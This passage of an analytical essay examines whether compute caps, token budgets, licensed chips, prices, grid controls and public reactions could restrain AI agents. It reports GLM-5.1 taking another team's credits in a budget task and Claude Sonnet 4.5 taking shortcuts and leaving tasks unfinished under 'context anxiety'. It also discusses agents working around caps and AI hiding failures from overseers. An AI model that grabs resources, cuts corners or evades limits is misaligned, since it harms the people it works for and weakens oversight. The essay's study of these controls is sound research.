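Throttling is therefore an engineered control, more like a thermostat than like Doppler broadening, and an operator can avoid it by installing better cooling. It also responds only to heat, so a chip throttles at the same temperature whether it is rendering a film or running an agent that is breaking into a bank. A more capable model doesn't necessarily make its chips hotter. Even when a chip does throttle, it keeps working, so the agent continues more slowly.

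### The minimum energy of computation

Physics also sets a minimum energy for some computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum rises with temperature, by about 22% between 20 °C and 85 °C, so in principle a hot computer has to spend more energy on each erased bit. This is real negative feedback that nobody designed.

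It is also far too weak to matter. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 700 watts to perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations (additions or multiplications of 16-bit numbers) per second. That is 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would still use more than 200,000 times the minimum energy. Newer chips have narrowed this gap only slightly. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory go below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one for AI.

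### Who senses, who acts and what happens by default

People have proposed limits at several levels, from a single task to every advanced chip in the world. They differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Limit | What senses it | Who or what acts | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory token budget | A server counts tokens | The model, which sees a countdown | The model usually finishes in time but may carry on |
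| Hard token limit | A server counts tokens | The server | The output ends |
| Hardware below a set capacity | Nothing, because the design fixes it | The designer, in advance | The AI keeps running within its capacity |
| Power cap on a data centre | A meter | Control software or a circuit breaker | Chips slow down or lose power |
| Training-compute threshold | The developer counts operations | A regulator | Training continues |
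| Chip with a renewable licence | The chip checks its licence | Whoever issues the licence | The chip stops |

The narrowest limits apply to a single task. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each producing a particular result with limited resources and time. A translation service, for example, stops when it has delivered the translation. A more capable service would stop sooner only because it finished sooner, and a customer could immediately give it more work.

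Commercial models already have limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget that covers everything a model does in response to one message, including its reasoning and the results it gets from tools. In one example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks code for security problems in three rounds and finishes with 81,000 tokens left. The model may exceed the budget if stopping midway through an action would be more disruptive than completing it. A separate hard limit cuts off the output of each request, but one task can involve many requests. If the budget runs out, a user can give the agent a new one by sending "Continue".

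In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limiting an AI's hardware to roughly human capacity. They cite an estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second. They recommend much less storage than a brain has, and consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe because the AI could store a copy of Wikipedia. They would also build in some human biases. For instance, an AI that underestimated how long tasks take might fail to plan a takeover.

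These numbers show how hard it is to choose a safe capacity. A hundred H100s can perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, enough to run many agents at once, and a model with eight billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise part of the problem. They note that the brain may use its operations inefficiently, so an AI with fewer operations could still outthink a person, and that a hardware limit fails if the AI can buy computing power online. They would therefore forbid the AI to change its own code, and they argue that an AI of human-level intelligence could not manipulate people into changing the code for it. This is doubtful, because people often manipulate each other. They also acknowledge that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight limits, and that nobody could extend the design to a safe superintelligence.

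A power cap covers a whole data centre and is easier to enforce because electricity passes through a meter. But like throttling, it restrains every program in the building equally.

Training-compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Exceeding a threshold doesn't by itself stop a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that it lead to further scrutiny, such as model tests and risk assessments, whose results would help decide any safety measures. Many models could need this scrutiny. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

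Licensed chips, by contrast, stop by default, like control rods that drop if the power fails. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described chips that run only while they hold a valid licence, which the issuer signs cryptographically. Officials who suspected a danger could stop a system by withholding the renewal. This is still an outside trip, because the issuer decides whether to renew. If the issuer sees no problem, even a highly dangerous AI will keep its licence.

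An owner might also tamper with a chip, or use one that needs no licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories of advanced chips and use features that report a chip's location. These measures are mainly meant to prevent smuggling to terrorists and hostile states, but any limit on computing power would need similar records.

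### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power or by finding more efficient algorithms (Barnett, 2025). A cap on computing power blocks only the first route. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching the same capability would take one thirty-sixth of the computing power after two years.

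To keep a cap of 10²⁶ operations equally strict, a regulator would have to lower it to about 1.7×10²⁵ after one year and 2.8×10²⁴ after two. If each H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 40% of its maximum, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, and one of 2.8×10²⁴ would occupy about 900. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, belonging to many more owners.

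A fixed power cap becomes less restrictive even faster, because chips also become more energy-efficient. If they perform 1.4 times as many operations per joule each year, the same electricity supports 8.4 times as much effective computing after one year and about 70 times as much after two.

The sixfold annual gain may be an overestimate, or may not last. With the threefold annual gain that Cunningham and colleagues used, a cap would loosen ninefold in two years. Such estimates also measure how little computing power developers need to match a capability that an earlier model already had. Going beyond the best existing model may be harder. A strict cap could also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need computing power for experiments. Epoch AI found that some improvements work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, made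 training 10 to 50 times more efficient at that scale, while other changes gave no benefit.

Even so, the Chinese company DeepSeek made a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. According to Epoch AI, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At the speed assumed above, that is about 4×10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU's threshold.

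*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, adds that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms, though computing power may still be the most important resource for research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. A threshold at that level might therefore have caught the strongest models, but it would have missed many that were close behind.

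Some people would limit capability more directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, the task developers first train it to do. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This kind of limit doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, because a more efficient training run reaches it with less computing power.

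Perplexity also leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan notes, teaches it to write code and solve science problems. The measure also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2, the one that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while the one that splits it into two has a loss of 0.6 per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's look much closer to any limit.

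Developers would also have little time to react. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity is between about 0.68 and 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Crossing that range would have taken 11 months at the old rate, but takes about seven weeks at the new one.

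In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose limiting how companies use their computing power rather than the total amount. Each company would log every job its chips run and publish audited totals. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Efficiency gains would weaken this limit as well, since the remaining 20% would support more research each year.

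### What an agent does when resources run short

An agent that is short of computing power can economise or try to get more. Newer models make economising easier. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that the model's lower effort settings, which use fewer tokens, often give better results than the second-highest setting did on earlier models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that this successor, at medium effort, roughly matches Fable 5 and costs less. A token budget that once ran out halfway through a job may therefore be enough for the next model to finish it.

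Agents can also pass work to cheaper models. In July 2026, shortly before the price of using Fable was due to rise, Willison (2026) told Fable to choose a less powerful model to do each programming task. When resources were scarce, the agents worked differently but did the same amount of work.

Whether an agent has a reason to get more resources depends on its goal. Suppose it needs 10 units of computing power to write 100 reports and has only 8, so it has a reason to get 2 more. A more capable agent might need only 4 units and would have no reason to look for more. For a limited job, greater ability reduces the motive to acquire resources. But if the goal is to make as much money as possible, the more capable agent can always use extra computing power, gets more out of each unit and is probably better at obtaining it. A cap then gives it a reason to get around the cap, which is positive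 feedback.

Current agents differ in this respect. In the budget task in *Instrumental Choices*, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and GPT-5.5 did not.

### Context anxiety

At least one model has stopped early because it seemed to be running out of room in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As a long task filled the window, the model summarised its progress and hurried to finish. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of room left, behaviour that Cognition called "context anxiety".

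This is the closest thing to self-limiting feedback that developers have reported in working agents. The agent's own work fills its context window, and a fuller window makes the agent more likely to stop. Unlike diminishing returns in research, this takes effect within a single run.

But it depended on the model's estimate of how many tokens it had left, and Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5's estimates were very precise but consistently too low. Reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt helped to keep the model working. When Cognition switched on a window of a million tokens but let the model use only 200,000, the model behaved normally because it appeared to have plenty of space. In a reactor, the feedback responds to the fuel's actual temperature, so changing the reading on a thermometer would not affect it.

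Anthropic saw the problem too. For long programming jobs, it periodically cleared Sonnet 4.5's context window and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, mostly didn't behave this way, so Anthropic dropped the resets, which its *Scaling Managed Agents* says were no longer useful.

Traces of this behaviour remained in newer models. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or cuts back its work. This happens most often when the software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or tell the model that it has plenty of space left. Its recommended instructions for Fable 5.1 include "Do not stop because the context or session is long."

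The general guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, still warned in late 2026 that Claude might wrap up early as it approached its context limit. It also lists "caution that builds up" among the ways Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models. If that caution grows with the length of a run, it could be another form of the same feedback, but the phrase alone doesn't show that it does.

The decline of context anxiety suggests that natural brakes on agents may not last. Developers treated it as a defect, overrode it with prompts and then released a more capable model, Opus 4.5, that mostly lacked it. Greater capability may not have been the cause, because Opus 4.5 was also trained differently. Either way, developers have a commercial incentive to remove it. Cognition now trusts Fable 5 to work through the night, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article promoting the model.

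Such a brake might not have made agents safer anyway. Some models in ShutdownMod sped up when they received a notice that they had used 95% of their tokens, and an agent that hurries to finish may skip its checks.

### Prices

Prices provide the clearest example of self-limiting feedback in the use of AI. When more people run agents, the added demand raises the prices of chips and electricity, and some users then run fewer agents. This happens without anyone having to decide that AI has become dangerous, and no single company can easily switch it off.

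High prices do little to limit AI where it is most useful. Suppose a task is worth $500 to a customer and uses $10 of computing power. The price of computing would have to rise 50-fold before the customer gave up. If algorithms become six times as efficient, the task uses $1.67 of computing power at the old price, and the price would have to rise 300-fold. More capable agents can therefore outbid other users for scarce chips, so prices restrain them less than they restrain weaker ones. High prices also encourage companies to build more chip factories and power stations, which brings prices down again over several years.

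Prices also affect how many agents run, rather than how any one agent behaves. If an operator has already paid for a week of computing time, a rise in chip prices on the second day gives the agent no reason to stop.

### Electricity grids

Large data centres can strain the grid that supplies them. Texas responded in 2025 with a law, SB 6, that covers new sites drawing 75 megawatts or more. These sites must have equipment that lets grid operators disconnect them in an emergency, so that fewer homes and businesses have to be cut off. Operators can also tell some sites to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators.

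More data centres make shortages more likely, and shortages lead to disconnections, so there is a feedback loop. But people and control equipment carry out the disconnection, so it is an outside trip. It responds to the state of the grid and would work the same way for an aluminium smelter. On a mild day with plenty of wind power, it would not restrain even a very dangerous agent. During a shortage, a company could run the agent on backup power or move it to a data centre in another state.

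### Reactions to incidents

Society can also respond to the harm that AI does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this kind of correction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). If AI systems cause small disasters before large ones, developers can fix the systems, customers can stop buying them and governments can restrict them. More harm would produce a stronger response, which could act as negative feedback on both the growth and the use of AI.

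Carlsmith does not assume that correction will work. Correction needs incidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, and it takes time. If AI capability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to investigate an incident and pass a law, capability will have grown eightfold by the time the law takes effect. People may also learn of a fault without correcting it, as happened with the RBMK's control rods between 1983 and 1986.

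Rival governments might react before any accident. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks that degrade training runs or physical attacks on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals have more reason to disrupt a project as it appears more threatening.

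This too would be a set of shutdowns triggered from outside, which would depend on intelligence agencies seeing the danger and leaders choosing to act. Rivals might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one in a small, efficient data centre. A more capable AI could make both kinds of reaction less reliable, because it would be better at hiding its failures and defending the computers it runs on.
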